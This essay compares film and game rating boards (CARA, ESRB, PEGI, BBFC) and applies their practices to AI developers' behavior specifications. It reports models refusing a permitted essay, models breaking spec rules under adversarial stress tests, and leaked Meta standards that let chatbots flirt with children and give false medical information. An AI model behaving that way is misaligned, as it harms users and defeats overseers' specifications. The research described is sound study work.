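CARA's raters must have children aged 5 to 15 when they join. They serve for up to seven years and must leave once all their children have turned 21. The chair selects them, trying to reflect the diversity of American parents, and promotes some to senior rater. Senior raters lead the discussions, and their children, like the chair's, may be of any age. The heads of the studios' and cinema owners' associations choose the chair, so parents in general have no say in which parents do the rating.

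Raters also become less typical the longer they serve, because few parents watch films for a living. The rules address this problem on a small scale by letting the chair space out screenings when a distributor submits several cuts of one film, so that raters don't lose their sensitivity to its content. The seven-year limit helps too, by bringing in people who have not yet rated hundreds of films. But the chair teaches new raters what standards most American parents apply, so they learn the board's idea of a typical parent as well as bringing their own experience.

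The ESRB relies less on its raters' resemblance to the people they stand for and more on training and precedent. It forbids raters any ties to the games industry and keeps their names secret. In 2020 it had two full-time raters and about five part-timers, according to the managers Harris interviewed for the board's official history (*A Conversation with Bill and Rocco*, 2020). At least three raters watch a video, prepared by the publisher, that shows the game's most extreme content and enough of the story to explain it. Each rater writes down a rating before speaking to the others, so that nobody just goes along with the group. They then discuss the game and write down a second rating.

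One rater presents the result to two managers, one of whom tracks how the board has rated similar games. Bill Garrity, the senior manager, gave the example of shooting games set in the Second World War. If the board has rated those with little blood Teen for 12 years, raters who want to rate a new one Mature have to explain how it differs. The managers can overrule the raters but rarely do.

Precedent makes the ratings consistent, which Garrity considers a source of the public's trust. But because each new game's rating has to match earlier ones, the ratings may be slow to reflect changes in parents' attitudes.

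An earlier interview, Game Developer's *This Game Is Not Yet Rated*, from around 2007, reports that the board preferred raters who had experience with children, at home or at work, and who could defend an opinion. Patricia Vance, the board's president at the time, said the raters included parents and non-parents, and both keen and casual players. The board recruited them from the New York area, which Vance defended as having one of the most diverse populations in the country. Even a panel drawn from such a diverse population may miss what worries parents in rural Alabama. The raters trained for three to six weeks and were supposed to take the point of view of the average consumer, especially parents, though Vance accepted that their own moral views would also play a part.

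Vance has since retired. Orit Michiel took over on November 2, 2026, as announced in ESRB's *Entertainment Software Rating Board Names Ratings Veteran Orit Michiel as President* (2026). Michiel had chaired the film industry's ratings appeals board and then led content policy at Netflix, according to 何's *ESRB 迎新總裁 前 Netflix 與 MPA 主管 Orit Michiel 接任* (2026).

### Officials and experts at PEGI

To get a PEGI rating, a publisher fills in a questionnaire about the game. The answers generate a provisional rating, which one of two administrators then checks. NICAM, the Dutch institute for classifying audiovisual media, checks games rated 3 and 7. The Games Rating Authority, which has a statutory role in the United Kingdom, checks those rated 12, 16 and 18. An administrator who disagrees with the provisional rating has to explain why. For games that go through the IARC questionnaire, the check can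 come after the game is on sale.

The administrators apply criteria that other people write. PEGI's code of conduct and Video Games Europe's *All About Games 2025 Key Facts report* (2026) name the bodies that shape and enforce those criteria.

| PEGI body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Mainly people from public authorities in the countries that use PEGI, among them civil servants, psychologists and legal advisers | Recommends changes to the system and its code |
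| Experts Group | Academics, classification specialists, industry experts, and representatives of parents and consumers | Advises on new technology and content |
| Management Board | Publishers, developers, console makers and trade associations, plus the chairs of the Council and the Experts Group | Guides the director general, who runs PEGI |
| Enforcement Committee | Twelve members, half of them publishers | Enforces the code and penalizes breaches |

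PEGI's published list for 2021 has 14 Council members, nearly all from public bodies such as the Norwegian Media Authority and the Austrian chancellery. The Experts Group had seven members. Three were university academics, two worked for the games companies Rockstar and Nintendo, and one came from a firm called Pappas & Associates. The seventh, from the Mothers' Union, a Christian charity, was the only one whose organization could claim to speak for parents.

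Jennifer Wacrenier, PEGI's head of operations, said in Gamereactor's *PEGI explains its "biggest update yet"* that these committees spent 18 months on the criteria that took effect in June 2026. Academics, specialists in protecting minors, ministries and media authorities took part, as did the industry. In PocketGamer.biz's *This is a fundamental shift in the way that games are rated*, Martine Spaans, vice-president of a European federation of game developers, says she sits on the Management Board and worked on the change.

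The result shows that experts can assess risks many parents have never heard of, such as "gacha" systems, in which players pay for a random prize. PEGI now gives a game with paid random items at least a 16. A game that removes players' progress if they don't return gets a 12, and one in which strangers can chat with no way to block or report each other gets an 18. PEGI also had evidence from Germany, where the USK had already made a similar change. In GamesMarket's *Lootboxes Now Automatically PEGI 16 in Changes Inspired by Germany*, the USK's managing director said that at least one of the new criteria had applied to about 30% of games submitted since then, and that around a third of those had received a higher rating. The change therefore raised the rating of roughly one game in ten.

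But expertise doesn't settle what the age ratings should be. A psychologist may be able to say how strongly a random prize tempts a 13-year-old, but whether 13-year-olds should face that temptation, and whether it is worse than losing a week's progress, are partly questions of value. Academics have no more authority on those questions than parents do. The committees chose the ages, though Wacrenier said that parents, consumers and governments had all asked for the change.

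### The BBFC's staff and the 12,000 people it asked

Compliance officers, who are BBFC employees, watch films and recommend ratings. They need no particular qualification, though experience in media regulation, law or child development is important, according to BBFC's *Who we are*. They work under a board of seven directors, a structure that BBFC adopted in January 2024. The government designates the president, the two vice-presidents and the chief executive as "statutory classifiers", who classify videos under the Video Recordings Act and are responsible for all classification policy. They meet monthly and also consider individual ratings that staff refer to them, according to BBFC's *Statutory Classifiers Minutes*. The current president is a former television newsreader, and one of the vice-presidents is a social worker by training.

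The other three directors advise on strategy and finances. They are a former Labour MP, a technology entrepreneur who started out in games, and a former head of Warner Bros.' home entertainment business in Britain. The BBFC also takes advice from a panel on children's viewing, which it set up in 1999. Since 2025 it has also taken advice from a forum of charities that includes the NSPCC and the Samaritans.

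The staff and classifiers work from published guidelines, which the BBFC revises every four to five years after consulting the public. For the latest revision it consulted 12,000 people across the United Kingdom in 2023, its largest number yet, according to BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences*. We Are Family, an agency that specializes in research with children and families, ran the consultation. More than 11,000 of the participants answered surveys, according to *BBFC's 2024 Guidelines Research*, a notice from MRS, Britain's market research society. Others joined focus groups or went to film screenings, and some teenagers watched films at parties with their friends. The agency set up a separate online community for material showing sexual violence, so that people could discuss it more openly.

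The agency showed participants 33 feature films, about 30 trailers and about 150 clips. In *Changing with the times* (Austin, 2024), David Austin, the BBFC's chief executive, explains that the board was especially interested in material on the border between two categories, and wanted to know which side people would put it on and why. A rating board learns much more from someone who watches a stabbing and says it belongs at 15 because of the blood than from someone who says in a survey that violence should be "handled responsibly".

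The new guidelines took effect on May 1, 2024, with these main changes:

- **Violence:** borderline scenes are more likely to get the higher rating if they are intense, bloody, sadistic or distressing.
- **Sex:** longer or more detailed scenes that would have passed at 12A are now more likely to get a 15. The board became more lenient about some sexual references on the border between 15 and 18, especially in comedies.
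- **Language:** some words that the board used to allow at PG now need a 12A, because parents worried that young children would repeat them.
- **Drugs:** the board became more relaxed about brief, undetailed cannabis use at 12A and about solvent misuse.

Austin calls the changes relatively minimal. Some were stricter and others more lenient, so consultation doesn't only make ratings stricter. American parents who disagree with a rating mostly want a stricter one, and a board that listened only to complaints would probably hear little from people who thought it too cautious about cannabis.

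The public's answers did not bind the BBFC. People thought its policy on solvents was too strict, but the board took expert advice before relaxing it. The board also chose the clips and decided what followed from the answers. Despite these limits, its consultation is the best evidence any of the four boards has that its standards match public opinion. In research it paid for, the BBFC also asked people directly whether they trusted its ratings, which the American survey did not. Of parents and carers, 90% said they trust the ratings all or most of the time, as did 88% of those aged 16 to 19, whose own viewing the ratings restrict.

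### Which parents make up the majority

CARA says that it tries to reflect "the current values of the majority of American parents", and that it does not aim to prescribe values or encourage parents to change theirs. A panel of parents is not an obvious way to apply this standard, even if the standard sounds modest and democratic.

Even a rating panel that resembles the public can misjudge public opinion if it is small. Suppose that 60% of American parents would give a film a PG-13 and 40% would give it an R. If nine randomly chosen parents voted according to their own opinions, a majority would choose the R about 27% of the time. With three parents, the figure would be about 35%.

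CARA reduces this risk by asking raters what most parents would think, not what they think themselves. But this makes it less important that the raters are parents, because a pollster with good data could answer the same question. When the association surveyed parents, most disagreed with CARA's rule on the single F-word, so the survey is a better guide to majority opinion on this point than the rules are.

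A panel is still useful because a survey's outline of an invented film doesn't convey the tone of a scene. Raters who have watched a film can tell whether a curse is a joke or a threat, and they can argue about it. A board that took the majority standard seriously would use surveys to set its general rules and a panel to apply them. The BBFC does roughly this, with professional staff in place of parents.

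The standard is also harder on some parents than on others, but those in the minority usually lose little because nobody enforces a rating at home. The content descriptor also helps, since a family that minds swearing more than blood can ignore the letter rating and read the reasons for it. A board seems to owe at least this much information to people whose values it has decided not to follow, so that they can reach a different answer without watching the film first.

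Descriptors don't help much against prejudice. Suppose most parents thought a kiss between two men less suitable for ten-year-olds than the same kiss between a man and a woman. Raters who followed the majority would have to give a film with the kiss between two men a stricter rating. CARA couldn't call this unfair without departing from its own standard, because it has promised not to suggest that parents' values should change. A diverse panel wouldn't solve the problem either. A gay father on the panel could tell the others what he thinks of the rating, but his job would be to report what most parents think.

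Experts have more room to resist. PEGI's code refers to the United Nations convention on children's rights, so its Council could refuse to treat the two kisses differently on grounds that don't depend on a poll. But nobody elected the Council, and parents who disagreed with it might reasonably ask why its values should prevail over theirs. Consultation falls in between. The BBFC can find out who disagrees and how strongly, and it looked separately at the views of parents, grandparents, teachers and young people, but it still has to choose one rating for everybody.

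A majority standard is therefore defensible when people who disagree with it can easily choose for themselves and another rule protects people from the majority's prejudices. CARA meets the first condition for most ratings, though not for a teenager who wants to see an NC-17 film in a cinema. Its published standard does not appear to include a rule that meets the second.

### How AI developers have asked the public and the experts

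AI developers have tried both consultation and expert advice, though on a smaller scale than the BBFC. In the best-known consultation, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults in 2023 to help write a constitution for a language model. Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept statements that both groups tended to support.

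About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more weight on balanced information and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each version. The two models were about equally capable, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from this research, about respecting disability rights.

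Requiring support from both groups protects minorities better than CARA's standard does. A statement that 60% of people support and 40% reject would pass a simple majority vote but could fail on Polis. Consensus is a good way to find principles that nearly everyone accepts, but it leaves out the most contested questions, and rating boards exist mainly for cases where people disagree. For instance, the two groups disagreed about whether a model should put the common good above individual liberty, so the public's constitution includes no position on it. A model still has to respond when a user raises the subject, and its response then depends on the rest of its training, which the developer controls.

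OpenAI's exercise, which it calls collective alignment, came closer to the BBFC's method because participants judged finished examples instead of abstract principles. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on contested subjects, ranked several possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with the Model Spec and reported in August 2025 that the two mostly agreed. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the spec, and its staff decided which to accept. They adopted some, put off one that would allow erotic writing for adults, saying it needed more work, and rejected one that would allow political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale persuasion.

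Turning down a popular proposal isn't necessarily a fault, since the BBFC didn't treat public opinion as binding either. The small sample is a bigger weakness. A thousand people in 19 countries is an average of just over 50 per country, and a poll of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is enough to identify a principle that almost everybody rejects, but far too few to tell whether Brazilian and Japanese users want different levels of gore in a war story. The BBFC asked 12,000 people in one country about a much narrower subject. The comments that OpenAI collects on the Model Spec can't make up for the small sample, because they come from whoever chooses to write in.

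In October 2025, OpenAI set up an expert council on well-being and AI. Its eight members are researchers and clinicians in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. OpenAI asked them what healthy use of its products looks like at different ages, and said it had already consulted many of them about its parental controls. OpenAI chose the members, can ignore their advice, and has said that it remains responsible for its own decisions. PEGI's experts have a stronger position because their chair sits on the board that guides the system, alongside the chair of a Council of public officials.

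Developers could improve on these exercises fairly cheaply by copying the BBFC more closely. To test how much gore people would choose, for instance, a developer could show several thousand of them finished versions of the soldier's death. It could then break down the results by country and age, and report separately on parents and people who write fiction.

The majority's answer would also do less harm in a chatbot than in a cinema, as long as a novelist who disagrees with it can change the default. It would be a poor basis for a hard limit or for a teenager's version of the product, because users who disagree cannot opt out.

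## What the boards publish and what they keep secret

People who can't opt out of a decision can at least ask how it was made. A rating board can disclose the criteria it applies, its reasons in a particular case, how its members voted, and who they are. The boards are fairly open about their criteria and much less open about the rest.

### Criteria, reasons, votes and names

All four boards publish criteria, though in different detail. The ESRB publishes short definitions of its categories and descriptors. CARA's rules are more specific. Any drug use initially means at least a PG-13, according to the Motion Picture Association, and a mature theme can't by itself take a film above PG-13. PEGI's criteria are the most exact, because publishers have to answer them as a questionnaire, which PEGI (2015) attached to its annual report. Since 2020, as PEGI's *What do the labels mean?* explains, any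 new game that encourages or teaches casino-style gambling gets an 18. Under the criteria of June 2026, a game with time-limited offers gets at least a 12, but the law firm Bird & Bird (2026) notes that this minimum can fall to 7 if spending stays off until a parent turns it on. A designer can work out the effect of such a rule before PEGI sees the game.

The boards publish less about individual cases. CARA gives a phrase such as "sexual content", which covers only what was strong enough to earn the rating. An R-rated film with that descriptor may also contain violence at the PG-13 level, so a parent who minds violence more than sex can't rely on the descriptor alone. The BBFC publishes a short line about a title's content and a longer, more detailed account. PEGI uses descriptors for ordinary ratings, but it also keeps a public list of disputed ratings, and the more recent entries include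 a few sentences of reasoning.

| Board | Criteria | Reasons in a case | Votes | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA | Written rules, online since 2007 | A descriptor | Secret | Chair and senior raters only |
| ESRB | Short definitions | Descriptors, and a content summary for boxed games | Secret | Raters' names secret |
| PEGI | Detailed questionnaire | Descriptors, and short explanations of disputed ratings | Not given in its list of decisions | Members of its Council, Experts Group and Complaints Board |
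| BBFC | Guidelines | Short and long content notes, and accounts of some notable cases | An outside appeals committee's vote is public in at least one case | Directors and statutory classifiers |

PEGI seems to think it could do better. In June 2026 PEGI listed making its process more visible among its next tasks.

### Fixed rules and judgment in context

In 2021 Riot Games appealed against the PEGI 16 rating for *Ruined King*, a game that contains an execution-style killing. Riot argued that the context of the killing made it suitable for younger players. The panel kept the rating because, in the words of PEGI's published list, "context is not a factor" in applying a criterion or awarding a rating.

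Other decisions on the list are just as literal. *Destiny 2* kept its 18 rating in 2017 because it shows violence against a restrained character, which matched one question about torture and another about violence toward defenceless characters. In 2022 the publisher of *80 Days* and *Overboard!* argued that the context of the simulated gambling took it outside the criterion. The panel replied that the player essentially learns the rules of a casino game, and kept the 18. For the fighting game *ARMS*, the panel had to decide whether question 22 or question 33 of the form applied.

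This approach makes ratings predictable. A publisher who knows the questions can usually work out the rating, which depends little on which administrator checks the game. Fixed questions also make the IARC system's automatic ratings possible. However, they force PEGI to treat some very different games alike. A war game that shows an execution to horrify the player gets the same rating as one that shows it for fun, although many parents would see a difference.

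PEGI considers context when it writes its criteria, not when it rates a game. For example, nudity outside a sexual context doesn't require any particular age rating. The panel's decisions go automatically to the Experts Group so PEGI can correct a criterion that produced a mistake. PEGI credits this practice with reducing disputes over the years. Publishers may also have become discouraged, since none on the list won a lower rating between 2015 and 2023, though the card game *Balatro* later got one.

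The BBFC explains publicly how it weighs context. In June 2007, when it still rated some games, it refused to give *Manhunt 2* a certificate. Players kill people with household objects in short, bloody video scenes. BBFC's *Manhunt 2* sets out the board's reasons, which included the game's "unremitting bleakness and callousness of tone". The board had passed the first *Manhunt* uncut at 18 four years earlier. It treated the sequel differently partly because of its narrative context and partly because players had little to do besides stalk and kill.

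Callousness of tone would be hard to capture on a yes-or-no form. But Rockstar, the publisher, could hardly have predicted the refusal from how the board treated the earlier game. The board's reasons also didn't persuade everyone who studied them. The outside appeals committee decided by four votes to three that a revised version should get an 18 rating. The High Court quashed that decision for errors of law, and the committee then reached the same result by the same margin.

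CARA combines the two approaches in its rule on harsh sexual expletives. A film that uses such a word more than once, or even once in a sexual sense, normally gets an R, but CARA can keep it at PG-13 by a special two-thirds vote because of the context or because the word is inconspicuous. A war documentary in which a frightened soldier swears twice could therefore get a PG-13.

The fixed part of the rule is predictable but hard to justify. The Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018) reports that a study the association commissioned found most parents would give a film an R at three or more uses of the F-word. The rule falls between that finding and the 2025 survey, in which most parents objected to even one use at PG-13. Any other number would be equally open to dispute.

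The flexible part has a different problem. Outsiders can't see how CARA applies it. CARA's rules don't require it to announce that a special vote took place or to explain the result, and the ballots never leave CARA. Because CARA keeps its reasoning private, a director whose film got an R has no published explanation of why another film with the same words got a PG-13. When a board applies a fixed rule, the criterion is most of the reason for the decision, so the board can say little else. A board that relies on judgment has to publish its reasoning, as the BBFC did for *Manhunt 2*, if anyone is to check whether it treats similar films alike.

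### The dispute over secrecy at CARA

CARA withholds the names of its ordinary raters to protect them from pressure by the public and by the producers and distributors whose films they rate. This concern is reasonable because an R can keep away much of a film's teenage audience, so a distributor would have an obvious motive to find out which parents had voted for it. Confidential ballots also let a rater disagree with the rest of the panel, or change position after the discussion, without having to defend this in public. Charles Rivkin, the association's head, told the Los Angeles Times in 2018 that it was a "misperception" to call the system secretive, and pointed to its surveys of parents. But parents can't learn from those surveys how CARA reached a rating, since the surveys only collect parents' opinions.

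The best-known attack on this secrecy is the documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006), whose director, Kirby Dick, revealed the identities of some raters. CARA gave the documentary an NC-17. In *Rated R for ridiculous* (January 2007), Dick pointed out that judges and school board officials also make important decisions, but under their own names, and that the public can detect improper influence more easily if it knows who is deciding. Dick objected even more strongly to the secrecy of the appeals board, which consisted almost entirely of executives from studios and cinema companies.

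The documentary also produced evidence for this argument. Dick found that the association had been breaking its own rule that raters must have school-age children, which no outsider could have discovered without learning who the raters were. Anonymity also does little to protect raters from the groups best placed to pressure them, the studios' and cinema owners' associations, whose heads choose CARA's chair.

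The two associations announced changes the same month. The Christian Science Monitor's *If it's rated 'R,' who brought all these children?* reported that CARA would post its rules and standards online, making them public for the first time. It would also describe the panel's make-up and let filmmakers refer to similar scenes in other films when they appealed. Dan Glickman, then head of the MPAA, admitted that the documentary had influenced the changes. CinemaBlend's *Documentary Forces MPAA To Make Changes* quotes him as accepting that the MPAA probably hadn't done all it could to explain the system.

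Dick called the changes "almost entirely cosmetic", which was about right on names. The association planned to identify three senior raters online, but by its own account in *Latest MPAA Ratings*, those names had always been public. The new right to cite other films was also weaker than it sounded. According to the Benton Institute's *Hollywood Rethinks Its Ratings Process* (2007), ratings officials wouldn't promise to follow precedent and said the context of the whole film would still guide them.

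Publishing the rules was a bigger change than Dick acknowledged. Until then, parents and filmmakers had no official text to compare a rating against. Anyone can now argue that CARA's expletive rule is too strict, or that its exception is too vague, because both are published.

CARA has since disclosed a little more about its raters. On the system's fiftieth anniversary in 2018, it reported that its nine raters were five mothers and four fathers from six states, who had worked in fields such as finance, construction and chiropractic care. It gave no new names and, as the Los Angeles Times noted, revealed nothing more about its methods.

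CARA could answer most of Dick's objections without exposing anyone to pressure. It could publish raters' names after they leave and, while they serve, let an outside auditor confirm that each is eligible. It could also publish vote totals without names, so that parents could see whether a PG-13 was unanimous or came close to being an R. Other boards' practices suggest that full anonymity isn't essential. PEGI has published the names of the seven people in the pool that hears complaints, and the BBFC names its statutory classifiers. But those people are mostly academics, officials and executives used to public roles, and a parent who has taken a few years out from social work to watch films may reasonably want more privacy.

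### Published documents and a leaked one

AI developers that publish a behavior document are about as open as the rating boards about their criteria, but less open about individual cases. A user who finds a model's battle scene oddly bloodless can read the Model Spec or Claude's constitution, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes an explanation of that particular answer. The model may offer an explanation, but it could be wrong.

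Most AI developers don't even publish their criteria. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* lists only OpenAI and Anthropic as having released such documents. Other companies also have rules, but outsiders may learn of them only through a leak.

Meta's rules for its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", were more than 200 pages long. They defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025) revealed the rules to the public in August 2025. They allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

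Meta's standards resembled a rating board's guidelines in form, drawing lines between similar cases. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* says a chatbot could be romantic with a child but couldn't describe sexual actions to the child in role play. It could produce a picture of a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, as long as he did not attack her. A board such as the BBFC would have tested lines like these on the public before adopting them. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the document, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News.

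Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. The company called their inclusion an error, which Senator Markey found inexplicable given who had reportedly approved them. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, complained that Meta retracted the passages only after they became public. Meta later said it would train its chatbots to avoid sexual flirtation with minors.

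The episode is good evidence for the publicity condition that Daniels and Sabin set for a fair process. Several departments approved the standards with the passage in them, and Meta removed it only after one news agency asked about it. If Meta had expected to publish the standards, somebody would probably have removed the passage much earlier.

Worse, a duty to publish could lead a company to write a bland document for the public and keep the detailed one for its staff. Chan worries that pressure to show compliance could make developers word their documents vaguely or leave out behavior they expect to have trouble achieving. The programmer Willison (2025) observed that confidential documents like Meta's are among the best guides to how we can expect these systems to behave. They are informative because staff use them. A developer that wants credit for openness should therefore publish the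 guidance its trainers and contractors work from, leaving out only the parts that would help an attacker.

### Whether models follow their documents

A parent who doubts a film's rating can watch the film and compare it with CARA's rules. Checking a chatbot this way is much harder because each user sees only their own conversations. Chan argues that without evidence of how closely models follow a behavior document, people may trust a model that ignores it. A developer could also respond to public criticism by revising the document without changing the model.

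A model can't follow its document consistently if parts of the document conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They sampled 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". AI models then wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. One request was for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve leading models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests, and most of the models did on more than 70,000.

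The researchers then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. Answers judged non-compliant or ambiguous counted as failures.

| Requests tested (1,000 of each) | At least one of the five models failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with each other | 82.1% | 5.1% |

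Zhang and colleagues were most interested in the requests that all five models failed. They reasoned that if five models give very different answers and none complies with the Spec, the Spec is probably at fault. Their examples include requests for information that could be dangerous but also useful for legitimate research. Answering could breach the Spec's safety rules, but refusing could breach its instruction to assume that users have good intentions.

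That reasoning is weaker when the models agree. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although they were supposed to present views from across the range of opinion under the Spec. The researchers treat this as a tension within the Spec, but OpenAI may have trained all five models in a way that departed from it. The percentages also come from requests designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use. Three of the five researchers had ties to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though they say they chose the Model Spec because no other detailed document was public at the time.

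For anyone who hopes to enforce a behavior document, the most important result is that any two of the AI judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. One disputed answer was a homeschool science curriculum for a parent who wanted no mention of evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 rated it compliant on the grounds that nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it noncompliant on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Two people could easily disagree in the same way, so the Spec's wording didn't settle the case.

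In March 2026, OpenAI published its own measurements of how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec. In one of them, a business has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer using a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-4o, released in 2024, complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are simple, everyday ones and the scores aren't weighted by importance. OpenAI also created the rules, the test and the grader. Even so, it has disclosed more about its models' errors than rating boards usually disclose about their own.

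Two researchers at a company called Confidential Core AI ran a harsher test. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted individual rules from the Model Spec and Claude's constitution and tested each with four prompts, from a direct request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. On the rules that each document states most firmly, they found large differences:

- **GPT-4o, on the Model Spec:** it broke the rule in 58 of 160 tests (36%), and broke 71% of the rules at least once.
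- **Claude Sonnet, on Claude's constitution:** it broke the rule in 3 of 87 tests (3%).
- **Claude Haiku, on Claude's constitution:** it broke none in 88 tests.

These figures are easy to misread. Rhodes and Singer call the rules "hard constraints", but they classified them by wording such as "must" or "shall", so most are not absolute limits like a ban on helping with a bomb. They left out 88 rules, which models usually obey, because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. They also found that extracting a rule often removes its qualifications, which makes models look less compliant than they are. They tested a version of GPT-4o that was sixteen months older than the version of the Spec. The newer GPT-5.5 did better on a comparable subset of the tests, breaking the rule 32% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

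The results also depend on which model does the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the main results. When the researchers had other companies' models regrade a sample, GPT-4o's failure rate on the firmest rules ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the study is better evidence of how the models compare on compliance than of how much each one complies.

Some of the gap between the two companies comes from their documents. The Claude models failed about 19% of the tests of the Model Spec's firmest rules, far more than on their own constitution, and models from companies with no connection to either document also scored better on the constitution than on the Model Spec. Clear rules make violations easier to identify, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a developer that writes precise rules can look worse than one that asks its model to use good judgment. PEGI takes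 the same risk when it publishes an exact questionnaire, since anyone can point to a game that got the wrong rating.

Anthropic's tests suit its constitution, which is less rule-bound. *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary, describes an AI investigator that invents situations in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. Each conversation gets a score from −3 to +3. The score can cover tone and judgment as well as firm rules, but an outsider would find it harder to dispute than a finding that a model broke a specific rule, such as one about haikus.

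Chan proposes that developers report test results for every behavior in their documents, or explain why they have none, and keep a public record of serious violations. The record could also include disputed answers, as PEGI's list of decisions does. For example, OpenAI could say whether the curriculum without evolution complied with the Spec, explain why, and then clarify the Spec's wording.

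## How a rating can be appealed

A public record of disputed answers would show users how a developer had settled each dispute, but users would also need a way to open a dispute themselves. Each of the four rating boards has had an appeals procedure for the company whose film or game it rated, but only PEGI's is also open to consumers.

| Board | Who may appeal | Who decides | Test | Known results |
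|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA | The film's producer or distributor | An appeals board, mostly from studios and cinema companies | Two-thirds must find the rating "clearly erroneous" | 165 of 428 appeals succeeded up to 2018 |
| ESRB | The game's publisher | Publishers, retailers and other professionals | Whether the rating should stand | No appeals up to about 2007 |
| PEGI | The publisher; consumers may complain | A Complaints Board with expertise like that of PEGI's Council and Experts Group | Whether the rating fits PEGI's criteria | 37 cases from 2004 to 2022, of which 15 lowered a rating and 5 raised one |
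| BBFC (videos) | The company that submitted the work | The Video Appeals Committee | The same legal test that the BBFC applies, by simple majority | Overturned the refusals of *Carmageddon* and *Manhunt 2* |

### CARA's appeals board

A film's producer or distributor can appeal a CARA rating only to get the next milder one. The distributor of an NC-17 film can ask for an R but not for a PG-13. A parent who thinks a PG-13 film deserved an R can't appeal at all. This procedure comes from CARA's July 2020 rules, which were still on its website in September 2025. The Motion Picture Association's revised *Advertising Administration Rules* (2025) took effect that August, but they cover only how companies advertise their films.

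The distributor must file the appeal within 25 business days of getting the rating and pay a tenth of the original rating fee, or $250 if that is more. The appeals board watches the film. The distributor's side then has 15 minutes to argue for a milder rating, CARA has 15 minutes to defend the existing one, and each side gets 10 minutes to reply. Neither side may mention how the rating would affect the film's earnings or how other countries have rated it. They may cite other films, but board members are warned that such comparisons can mislead. The board votes by secret ballot, and the Motion Picture Association excludes the press and forbids members to discuss the hearing with outsiders.

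Each studio in the association can name three members of the appeals board, and so can each of up to eight cinema companies. The board also has places for independent film companies and for up to four organizations outside the industry that know what parents consider suitable. A company has one vote at a hearing however many members it sends, and members can't hear an appeal in which their own company has an interest. A hearing normally needs nine members, including three from the studios' side and three from the cinemas' side, but nobody from outside the industry has to be there.

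To change a rating, a distributor must convince two-thirds of the members voting that the rating is "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with CARA's standards for that rating. In 2022 the vote on the horror film *Infinity Pool* was a tie, so the film kept its NC-17.

This high threshold protects ratings from distributors who only want a bigger audience. But parents who disagree with a rating mostly want a stricter one, which the appeals board cannot give. Parents have slightly more say over the rating rules, since anyone may propose a change, but the heads of the studios' and cinema owners' associations decide whether to adopt it.

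In the rating system's first fifty years, CARA rated 29,791 films, distributors appealed 428 of the ratings, and the appeals board overturned 165 (MPAA, 2018). Appeals changed about 0.6% of all ratings but succeeded 39% of the time. Distributors presumably appeal when they think they can win, so the 39% doesn't mean that CARA gets two ratings in five wrong, but it does suggest that the appeals board was willing to disagree with the raters. The small number of appeals is harder to interpret, because distributors may have thought most ratings fair or may have found it cheaper to cut a few seconds and resubmit the film.

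Appeals have since become rarer. They averaged eight or nine a year up to 2018, but CARA (2024) puts the usual number at fewer than five, out of 500 to 600 films. Its website lists six results from September 2019 to May 2024 and, as of August 2026, none since. *The Banker* and *Asteroid City* had their R ratings overturned, and the other four films lost their appeals. The notice for one of the four, *The 4:30 Movie*, names the people who argued for each side, including the director, Kevin Smith, but doesn't explain the decision, so other distributors can't learn from it why the appeal failed.

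### Why game publishers revise instead

The ESRB's appeals procedure seems to have had little or no use. Around 2007 Patricia Vance, then its president, told Game Developer that the ESRB had rated more than 15,000 games and no publisher had ever appealed. A group of industry members, retailers and other professionals would have heard both sides of an appeal, without involving the original raters. The ESRB still described an appeals board of this kind in 2011. *A Brief History of the ESRB* (Deco, 2017) says that appeals had "largely gone unused", which leaves it unclear whether there had been any.

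ESRB's current *Ratings Process* doesn't mention appeals. A publisher either accepts the rating or revises the game and resubmits it, which restarts the process.

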